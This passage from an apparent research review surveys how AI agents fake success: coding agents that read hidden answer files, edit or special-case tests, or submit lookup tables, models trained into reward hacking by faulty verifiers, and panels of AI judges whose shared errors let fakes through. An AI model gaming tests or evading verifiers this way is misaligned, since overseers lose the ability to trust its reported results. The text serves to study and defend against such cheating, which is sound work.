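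This works only if the predictor determines whether the diamond is present and uses the answer for all its predictions, which it may not do. A model that predicts software tests could check the lines of code each test runs, one test at a time, without working out whether the whole function is correct. In ARC's worst case, where no efficient method can tell the two causes apart, there would be nothing for a probe, or a researcher studying the model's internal workings, to find.

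Exclusion fine-tuning is meant to exploit the difference in causes. It continues training the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases in which they all are. The model still learns to predict each measurement separately on all the data. Ideally, it will base its overall prediction on whether the diamond is present, not on the separate signs of tampering that explain each false reading.

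Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the vault, but a simpler version without the separate predictions scored 0.90. The success of exclusion fine-tuning therefore probably has little to do with the reasoning behind it.

### Results on the four datasets

Two other methods use probes. The "dirtiness" probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fakes will look less familiar than real positives. Concept erasure first strips the model's internal activity of information about whether all measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set.

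| Dataset | Methods that beat the simplest approaches | Comparison with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | Tampering probe (0.93), dirtiness probe (0.91), exclusion fine-tuning (0.89), concept erasure | Disputed |
| Stories | Tampering probe, followed by the dirtiness probe and concept erasure | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Tampering probe and dirtiness probe | Well below |
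| Function correctness | None | Well below, although the ceiling was itself low |

The entry for the vault is "disputed" because *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* contradicts itself. It says in its summary of the datasets that four methods came close to the ceiling, but in its main discussion of the vault that none did.

Even a tampering probe with a score of 0.93 would reject many real positives. To use the probe, a developer has to choose a cut-off. The researchers estimated one from unlabelled scores, aiming to let through 5% of the fakes, and it let through 3.8%. If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, that cut-off would also reject about 38% of the real positives. Among the 10,000 untrusted training programs with three positive measurements, it would accept about 5,000 real positives and 76 fakes. The share of fakes would fall from 20%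 to 1.5%, but the developer would discard about 3,000 programs in which the diamond was safe.

The probe may also have learned patterns specific to these programs. The scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced common Python words and symbols with random letters, which suggests that the models relied little on prior knowledge of code. But the methods worked about as well on hard actions that the researchers had kept out of training, so they had not just memorised particular tricks.

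A variant of the stories exposed a more serious weakness. When the researchers added a passage stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering, the tampering probe failed. It had apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence rather than whether tampering occurred, and the auditor finds no evidence when a fake succeeds.

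This resembles ARC's human simulator, but it was not inevitable, because training a new model on the same disagreements worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. The researchers suspected that learning to predict the measurements had made the first model too sensitive to what the auditor would notice. Having a model state such predictions is unrealistic, but a capable AI could well work out on its own what an auditor would find.

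### Later work on unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an AI's output because it arises in an unusual way. In 2024, Erik Jenner wrote in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that most of Redwood's methods were fairly simple and that better ones probably existed. Redwood had no concrete plans to continue the work itself. Jenner also asked whether an AI trained against such a detector would stop tampering or just learn to evade it.

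Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea of different causes without any sensors that could disagree. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. Detectors learned what normal internal activity looked like from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to flag the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

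Sometimes the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, so the output is the same for a different reason. One detector, which could also use unlabelled examples from the test, averaged 0.93 on these cases with Mistral and 0.81 with Llama. This is encouraging for the second hope, although the detector may have recognised the type of name instead of the faulty rule. Most of the tasks were easier in an earlier version with only two names, which suggests that the names revealed some of the answers.

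No detector worked for every model and task. With Llama, average scores on the non-arithmetic tasks were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Tasks that were hard for one detector also tended to be hard for the others, and two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.97. Redwood had suggested combining several methods, but that will help less if they fail on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought such detectors might be useful when mistakes are not very harmful, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better ones.

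### Fakes that nobody chose

These experiments test whether a detector can recognise a fake, not whether faking takes less effort than doing the task. The protector and robber in the vault follow randomly assembled instructions, and neither gains anything from the result. The researchers also chose how many fakes to include. The training data contained one fake positive for every four real ones in the vault and one for every ten in the text dataset, so these ratios don't show how often an AI would cheat.

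In the two vault examples, saving the diamond takes one action by the protector and faking its presence takes three. This fits the argument for optimism but isn't evidence for it, because nobody searched for the easiest fake. The researchers also didn't add measurements to see whether faking became harder. Testing the cost claim or the increment claim would require an agent that can choose between doing the task and faking it, as in later experiments with coding agents.

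Such an agent could also make the tampering probe harder to train. Roger and colleagues point out that an AI has an incentive to avoid leaving evidence, so there may be few failed fakes to learn from. If the cheat in the earlier calculation had a 99% chance of fooling each sensor instead of 90%, three sensors would catch only about one failed fake for every 33 successful ones. The overseer would need about 31 sensors to restore the original ratio of roughly one to three.

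The researchers suggest making the missing examples deliberately. People could write partial fakes, even if they can't produce complete ones. Developers could also train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for disagreement and let it tamper in a safer environment. Both methods assume that these fakes resemble the ones the real system would attempt.

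## Coding agents that can cheat or solve

Later experiments let AI agents choose between doing a task and faking it. Nobody in the software vault made that choice about guarding the diamond. The agents are language models that can use tools and act over many steps. Each agent gets a task it may be able to do honestly and a shortcut it isn't supposed to take. Researchers can make the task harder or the shortcut harder to find, and see whether the agents' choices depend on which is easier.

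### Games with planted shortcuts

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, used text-based games in which the agent can make moves and browse files where the researchers have planted shortcuts. In the single-player games, one file may contain the solution, and another may show the game's code, including a mistake the agent can exploit. Software records when an agent opens the solution or exploits the mistake, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether it cheated. Browsing the files uses no turns.

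In one experiment, researchers varied the difficulty of three games. They cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and scrambled a sliding-tile puzzle with 5 to 50 random moves. Five models (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6) played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for a total of 750 games. For most models and games, cheating became more common with each increase in difficulty. Each rate is based on ten games, so a single game changes it by ten percentage points, and the general trend is more reliable than any one rate.

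A second experiment used only Wordle and varied how hard it was to cheat. The only shortcut was to read the file with the answer. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the next level, the file sat in the agent's starting folder among other files. At later levels it was deeper in the folders, and at the last it was also encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere. Each model had 30 runs at each level, 900 in all. Cheating fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 cheated in every run when the prompt gave the file's location and in none when they had to look for it.

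Effort alone probably doesn't explain that drop from 100% to 0%, because an agent at the second level could find the file with a single command that lists the folder's contents. An agent may take a prompt that gives a file's location as permission to read the file, and an agent that never looks around won't know that a shortcut exists. The decline in the other three models is better evidence that effort matters, since those models kept looking for the file when they hadn't been told where it was.

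Cheating may also get easier with repetition. Roth and colleagues had three of the models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the answer file, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. The researchers call this "addictive". A simpler explanation is that a model only has to find the shortcut once and can then reuse it, much as Volkswagen could put the same software into every car.

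Agents may also cheat more after learning that a cheat goes unpunished. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the effect depended on staying in the same conversation, which suggests that habit may play a part as well as a lower perceived risk.

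Agents also took some kinds of shortcut much more often than others. Across 12 models and 21 games, they exploited mistakes in the code in 35% of runs on average and opened hidden solutions in 13%. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited mistakes in 28% of runs. Models may treat one shortcut as clever play and another as cheating, even if both take the same effort.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, repeated the experiment with 89 realistic programming tasks and newer models. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open. Agents again cheated more on harder tasks, with difficulty measured by the average time models took to solve them. A long task also gives an agent more time to find the folder, although half of the first cheats came in the first quarter of a run.

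Warnings changed how often the models cheated, even though they didn't make the shortcut harder to take. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 34.5% of the tasks with no warning, on 15.9% after a general warning against unintended solutions, and on none after being told not to open solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more after the general warning (59.8%) than without one (47.7%), and still cheated on 16.3% of tasks when told not to read the folder.

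These experiments support the assumption behind the argument for optimism, that agents tend to fake less when faking becomes harder relative to doing the task. They don't test the increment claim, because the researchers varied the difficulty of the game or the shortcut, not the number of independent sensors.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 programming puzzles, and altered their tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that the right answer is 2 while a test requires 3. The prompt told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

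GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks when one test had a wrong expected result, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong expected result. In the Terminal Bench study, the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 still passed between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks they tried.

Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy repair tasks than on those of hard ones. Honest work could not succeed on any of these tasks, so only the difficulty of cheating varied. The researchers suggest that on a hard task, an agent may need more time to understand the software even if it is only trying to pass the tests. If that is right, the result is consistent with the games despite seeming to contradict them, because in the games the shortcut stayed the same and honest success became harder.

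Agents rarely try hard before they cheat, which does not fit easily with the idea that they cheat because it takes less effort than solving the task. *Truthgate* (2026) compared 55 cheats on impossible tasks with 305 runs without cheating. The median cheat came at the agent's fourth turn, and 16 of the 55 agents wrote a special case for the bad test before running any tests. The number of consecutive failed attempts predicted cheating no better than chance. Agents can see the contradiction by reading the test, so they may have decided immediately that an honest solution was hopeless, but they may also have a habit of satisfying whatever test they read.

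The agents may also have misunderstood what their users wanted. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the original prompt asked for code that followed the specification and said the work would be accepted when all tests passed. Five models cheated in 88% of runs. With one more sentence stating which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 the agent left the bad test failing and reported the conflict. The added sentence may have removed a misunderstanding, but it also made a previously impossible task easy, because an honest report now counted as success.

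Giving agents an official way to give up can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating on the repair tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Prompts are also less effective in some settings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. AI judges classified 57% of submissions as reward hacking, and a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only six percentage points.

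Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an agent given an obviously impossible task may treat the test as broken and repair it openly. Their own tasks look feasible and make clear that the user expects independent work. Nine recent agents still cheated, at average rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected, found a colleague's designs, wrote that it shouldn't look at them, and opened the file in its next step. Misunderstanding can't explain that case, though the cheating did follow a series of failures.

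### A test suite as a set of sensors

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Each test is a coarse sensor because it covers only that one input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a suite of 100 tests leaves nearly all of them unchecked.

The tests also tend to share weaknesses, because they often sit in one file, run on the same machine as the agent's program and report through the same script. An agent that can tamper with any of these may be able to falsify a hundred results as easily as one. In ImpossibleBench, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by changing the tests on the tasks where the tests were contradictory.

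Zhong and colleagues tried two restrictions. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and was especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write programs that recognised particular tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made agents worse at the solvable versions of the tasks, because they could no longer read the tests to find their own mistakes.

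A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this with 154 hard programming puzzles. It hid 30% of each puzzle's tests, up to ten, and let the agents see and edit the rest.

On the 145 puzzles with clear instructions and fair tests, OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its program once, Claude Code did so three times and Gemini CLI never did. On the nine puzzles whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the puzzle's rules, Codex did so four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. As in ImpossibleBench, cheating was far more common when honest work could not reliably pass. The four newer models in the Terminal Bench study reward hacked in at most 2% of their EvilGenie runs. Gabor and colleagues caution that a falling rate on a fixed set of puzzles may only mean that agents now cheat on harder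 ones instead.

Claude Code also wrote 30 programs that used a rough rule, such as returning 0 for every large input, instead of solving the puzzle. Twenty-four failed the visible tests. The other six passed them, and three of those also passed the hidden tests. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had some of the same gaps.

With so few hidden tests, even a fair selection would let many wrong programs through. If a program gives wrong answers on a share w of inputs, and the overseer draws n hidden tests at random, then

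chance that the program passes them all = (1 − w)ⁿ

A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes ten such tests about 60% of the time and 100 tests about 0.6% of the time. Adding hidden tests therefore makes a flawed program much less likely to pass, as adding Miller–Rabin rounds does for a composite number, provided the tests cover the inputs on which the program fails.

### When the real program is the easiest to write

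*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write 30 larger programs, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the instructions require, so a program that meets the instructions should pass both.

Every model tested passed nearly all the visible tests, but the models often did much worse on the hidden tests, especially for large programs. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Program length explained only part of the variation.

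The reference code for the long jobs was about nine times as long as for the short ones, but the number of visible tests hardly changed. The short jobs had an average of 53 tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about 96 lines per test. The long ones had 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or about 844 lines per test. With tests as the sensors, this matches the reply about few sensors and many degrees of freedom.

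Most of the failures were not deliberate cheating. On a database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for each feature. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces didn't work together. The program is still a fake positive on the visible tests, even though the agent may have been trying to build a real database.

One agent, asked to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run), produced a much plainer fake. It recorded the right outputs for the visible tests in advance and wrote a program that looked them up. An earlier attempt in the same run had been a real but incomplete compiler. The software managing the run kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

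| Compiler | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |
| Incomplete real compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
| Claude's C Compiler | 186,000 | 97.8% | 83.3% |

A computer can fill in the lookup table automatically, so faking more visible tests of the same kind would hardly have taken more effort, even though the table would have grown. With 46 visible tests, it used about 63 lines per test. At that rate, a table for 800 tests would be about as long as the 50,000-line reference compiler, but far easier to produce than its length suggests. The table is useless against hidden tests, because the agent can't record answers to tests it hasn't seen.

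This is the software case that best supports the argument for optimism. If the hidden tests are numerous and varied enough, a program has to translate unfamiliar source code correctly to pass them, and the most practical way for an agent to produce such a program is to write a compiler. The agent might still hand the work to an existing compiler if it had access to one, so the overseer would have to block that access too.

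The third compiler in the table shows how far a large test suite can take an agent, even when the tests aren't secret. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed them all and compiled over 97% of the valid programs in the hidden tests that combined features. It mostly failed on programs that contained errors, which a compiler should reject. The standard collection checks only whether valid programs run correctly, so adding another thousand tests of that kind, like adding meters to line B of the power grid, would not have exposed the problem.

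The overall score of 83.3% makes the compiler look somewhat better than it is, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the standard collection it had already passed. The compiler failed about 50 tests, nearly all of them among the 61 that contained errors.

Showing agents more varied tests gave mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on a database task shrank from 35 percentage points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to meet more demands on closely connected code. More visible sensors seem to help when the agent can do the task but hasn't had a reason to, and may do little good when the task is beyond its ability.

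### When training favours wrong answers

The agents in these experiments had already finished training. During training, developers often reinforce the answers accepted by a verifier, a program or model that classifies answers as successes or failures. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this makes a model worse at the intended task.

They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the chance that it accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then p(1 − q). Training keeps raising p, but correct answers become less common whenever

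p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the loss from wrong answers replacing correct ones among those accepted. The right side is the gain from accepting more answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers and 30% of those are wrong. If a little training raises acceptance by 1 percentage point and the wrong share by 2, the loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1 point and the gain is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The reward rises, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct falls by about 0.3 points.

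A second condition gives the reason q might grow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the adjustments to the model's parameters that most quickly make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. The wrong share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term measures a side effect of learning to favour correct answers over rejected ones. It is positive if the same adjustments also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones, and negative if they favour correct answers over wrongly accepted ones. The second term is never negative. It grows with q because wrong answers that are already common earn more of the reward and so influence training more.

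For example, if the first term is −0.2 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 1, the wrong share shrinks when it starts below 20% and grows when it starts above 20%. All these quantities can change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

The difficulty of faking isn't a term in either condition, but it affects which answers the model already tends to give. A model is likely to produce an easy fake often, which makes q large from the start, but it may never try a difficult one and so never be rewarded for it. A fake that is no easier than a real solution can also spread if it is common enough at the start or if training on correct answers happens to encourage it.

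Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 more rounds of training with the verifier, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

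The researchers also proved that no one can detect this failure from the training records alone, because the verifier gives the same rewards whether the answers it accepts are right or wrong. Detecting it requires an outside source of truth. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the final answers were right. A few reliable checks can therefore expose errors that would stay hidden however many times the same faulty verifier was consulted. The method depends on the checks being right and on the fakes they find resembling the ones they miss.

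Verifiers also make different kinds of errors. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain automatic decisions to allow or block an action. They could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation.

One faulty verifier checked only that the listed facts were enough to justify the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant facts, so the model learned to pad its lists. Its score from the verifier reached 0.94 while the true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact score raised true quality to 0.87. Random mistakes in the verifier slowed learning but did not give the model a pattern to exploit. Over-generous verifiers caused harm in every repeat of the experiment, though the amount varied.

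Independent errors also matter because training can average out random mistakes, but it tends to find and reinforce a mistake that always favours the same kind of answer.

### Hardening the verifier

Developers can also repair a verifier before they use it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that found ways to cheat on 409 of 1,860 programming tasks. The researchers then built a two-stage automatic repair process.

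The first stage separates the verifier from the agent. The agent works on one virtual machine, and only its finished files go to another, where the tests run. This removes much of the shared point of attack. In the second stage, one AI agent tries to cheat with full knowledge of the verifier, and another repairs each weakness the first one finds. The process accepts a repair only if known honest solutions still pass and a fresh agent can still solve the task.

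Zeng and colleagues used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to repair 102 tasks, then had stronger models attack the repaired tasks. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5.

| What the agent tries | Original tasks | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheating without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with hints about known methods | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
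| Cheating after reading the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation removed most of the known methods. When the researchers made the repairs without separation, attacks with hints still succeeded 82% of the time. Repairing individual tests does little if an agent can interfere with the machine that runs them.

Separation hardly affected attackers who could read the verifier, because they could prepare files that satisfied its checks. Repairs helped more, reducing these attackers' success rate from 96% to 77% after two rounds, but it was still 63% after fifteen. On two other collections of tasks, the final rates were 74% and 81%. Much of the protection therefore depends on the agent not knowing exactly what the verifier checks.

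Hardening a verifier can also make the task harder to solve honestly. When the researchers skipped the checks on honest solutions, the repaired verifiers let through slightly fewer attacks, but Claude Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 71% because some of the repairs blocked legitimate solutions.

Even so, hardening the verifiers made solving more likely to succeed than cheating on these 102 tasks. With full knowledge of the original verifiers, Claude Opus 5 had a 99% success rate when cheating and 93% when solving the task. After hardening, those rates were 63% and 91%. They don't account for the time and computation each route takes, but they suggest that solving the task had become the better option for this agent.

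However, the researchers had chosen tasks that the weaker model could already solve, so the stronger models could easily solve them honestly. If Claude Opus 5 could solve only half of a harder set of tasks but could still cheat on 63%, cheating would again be more likely to succeed than solving, the same reversal as with the rare primes.

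## Panels of AI judges and their shared mistakes

Developers can check a program by running tests, but they can't test whether a medical answer is sound or an essay is good in the same way, so they often ask another AI model to judge. A single judge has its own quirks, so some developers use a panel of several models, often from different companies, and take the majority verdict. Researchers can run the same judges on thousands of items with known answers and measure how often they make the same mistakes, which is much harder with cameras or Moon laboratories.

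### Why a panel ought to work

The idea that a panel can be more accurate than a single judge goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several judges answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. The majority's accuracy then approaches 100% as the panel grows, and if the judges are equally good, the majority is right more often than any one of them. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

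Nine copies of the same judge would always vote the same way, so their majority would be right only 70% of the time. How much a real panel gains depends on where it falls between identical judges and independent ones.

Software engineers once had a similar hope for N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several people each write a program from the same specification, and a voter picks the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), using 27 versions from two universities. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but several of them failed on the same input much more often than independent programs would have.

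Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that it examined only the independence of failures. The result shows that keeping programmers apart is not enough to make their mistakes independent, but it doesn't show that voting is useless. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, now that language models write programs cheaply.

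### Nine judges that count as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) ran the same kind of test on a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. On 1,000 pairs from the main dataset, each judge was wrong between 28% and 36% of the time.

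Kohli then measured the correlation between the errors of every two judges. The correlation is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, a correlation of 0.391 means both are wrong on about 17% of items, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of judges. Suppose there are k judges, the error of each has variance v, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error adds up k terms of size v, one per judge, and k(k − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair, and divides the total by k²:

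variance of the average error = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With m independent judges, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For k = 9 and r = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so m = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation brings m closer to 1/r, which is about 2.6, but cannot raise it above that limit.

| Judges | Effective number if r = 0 | If r = 0.2 | If r = 0.391 |
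|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.6 |

Kohli's panel chose the correct label 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. In a simulation that kept each judge's pattern of errors but made the votes independent, the panel was correct about 94% of the time. On two other datasets of the same kind, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

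Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong much more often than independent judges would be. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli estimates that independent judges would be wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts, or one in 5,000.

### Hard questions and human judges

Judges could make mistakes on the same questions simply because some questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much the 100 people had disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

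Disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for a language model. All nine models might misread a sentence that no person would. But an overseer who relies on the panel has the same problem whether we attribute the mistake to a difficult item or to a flaw the models share.

The answers treated as correct are also open to doubt, because the most common label on an ambiguous pair may just be the more popular reading. This doesn't explain much of the result either, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

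People did better than the nine models, whose labels counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones per item. Ten human labels per item counted as 5.8 on the main dataset and between 4.0 and 4.8 on the other two. I would not read too much into the size of the difference. Real people carry habits from one item to the next, but the simulated people could not, because Kohli drew the ten labels for each item at random from the pool of 100. Kohli also used the same pool to decide which answer was correct.

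### Choosing different judges

Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduced the shared errors in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same family and 0.39 between two from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the closest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes also helped little, since the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. An extra judge can even make a panel worse, as removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised this panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

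*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) found a somewhat higher effective number of judges. Its main panel used five open-weight models (models anyone can download), each with two prompts, to decide which of two responses was better. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten judges counted as 3.51 independent judges. The study also tested newer and more capable models on 400 of the same comparisons.

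| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models made few mistakes, but they made them together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing strong and weak models gave the highest effective number, because their errors had little in common. The mixed panel's majority vote wasn't the most accurate on this dataset, but it was on a second dataset about the safety of responses, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three leading models. The effective number measures only how much the judges' errors overlap, so a few excellent judges who make similar mistakes can still be better than a varied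 group of mediocre ones.

A panel can be useful even when its judges make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. These were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel was more accurate than any of its members. Another option is to use the panel only where it is reliable. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases where judges are likely to miss the same false claim and has those checked against sources, which are a different kind of sensor.

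### When a system picks what the judges like

Nobody in these studies was searching for answers that the whole panel would overrate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what happens when a system writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. They split each judge's error into a part that the whole panel shares, with variance C, and a part of its own, with variance U. For J judges,

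variance of the average error = C + U/J

Adding judges reduces only U/J. Take C = 0.4 and U = 0.6, so that one judge's error has a variance of 1. If large errors are no more common than in a bell curve, and the panel has no constant bias, the average amount by which the panel overrates the best-scoring of K answers is at most

√(2 × variance of the average error × ln K)

For 32 answers, the limit is 2.63 with one judge and 1.68 with a hundred, and no panel can bring it below 1.67. If the system writes 1,024 answers, the limit for a hundred judges rises to 2.37. These are upper limits rather than predictions, but they show how writing more answers can undo much of the reduction from adding judges.

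Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would for a better answer. Afrin and Shihab proved that no one can distinguish the two cases using the scores alone, so overseers need some outside evidence of quality, as they did with the faulty verifier that Moya and colleagues studied.

They also had a panel of five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The panel overrated its choices less than single judges did and picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. But it picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, though about 37% had one among the 32.

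Training a model on judges' verdicts tests the judges harder than using them to choose among finished answers, because the model keeps adjusting to whatever they reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned mathematics from the verdicts of several evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The same thing happened with a single evaluator, although the reward rose more smoothly with several.

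### Training on a checklist

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) follows this process in detail. In rubric-based training, each question comes with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A verifier model marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the met items' share of the total weight.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in some runs, which is cheap and fairly weak at this job, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the rubric items newly credited by the verifier were rejected by all three panel members.

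| Subject | New credits rejected, weak verifier | New credits rejected, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel judged about two thirds of the model's newly earned credit to be undeserved. An ordinary accuracy check before training would not have suggested such a high share, since the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical rubric items and gave undeserved credit on only 10%. The two measures have different denominators, but the contrast makes sense because training also reinforces the verifier's mistakes.

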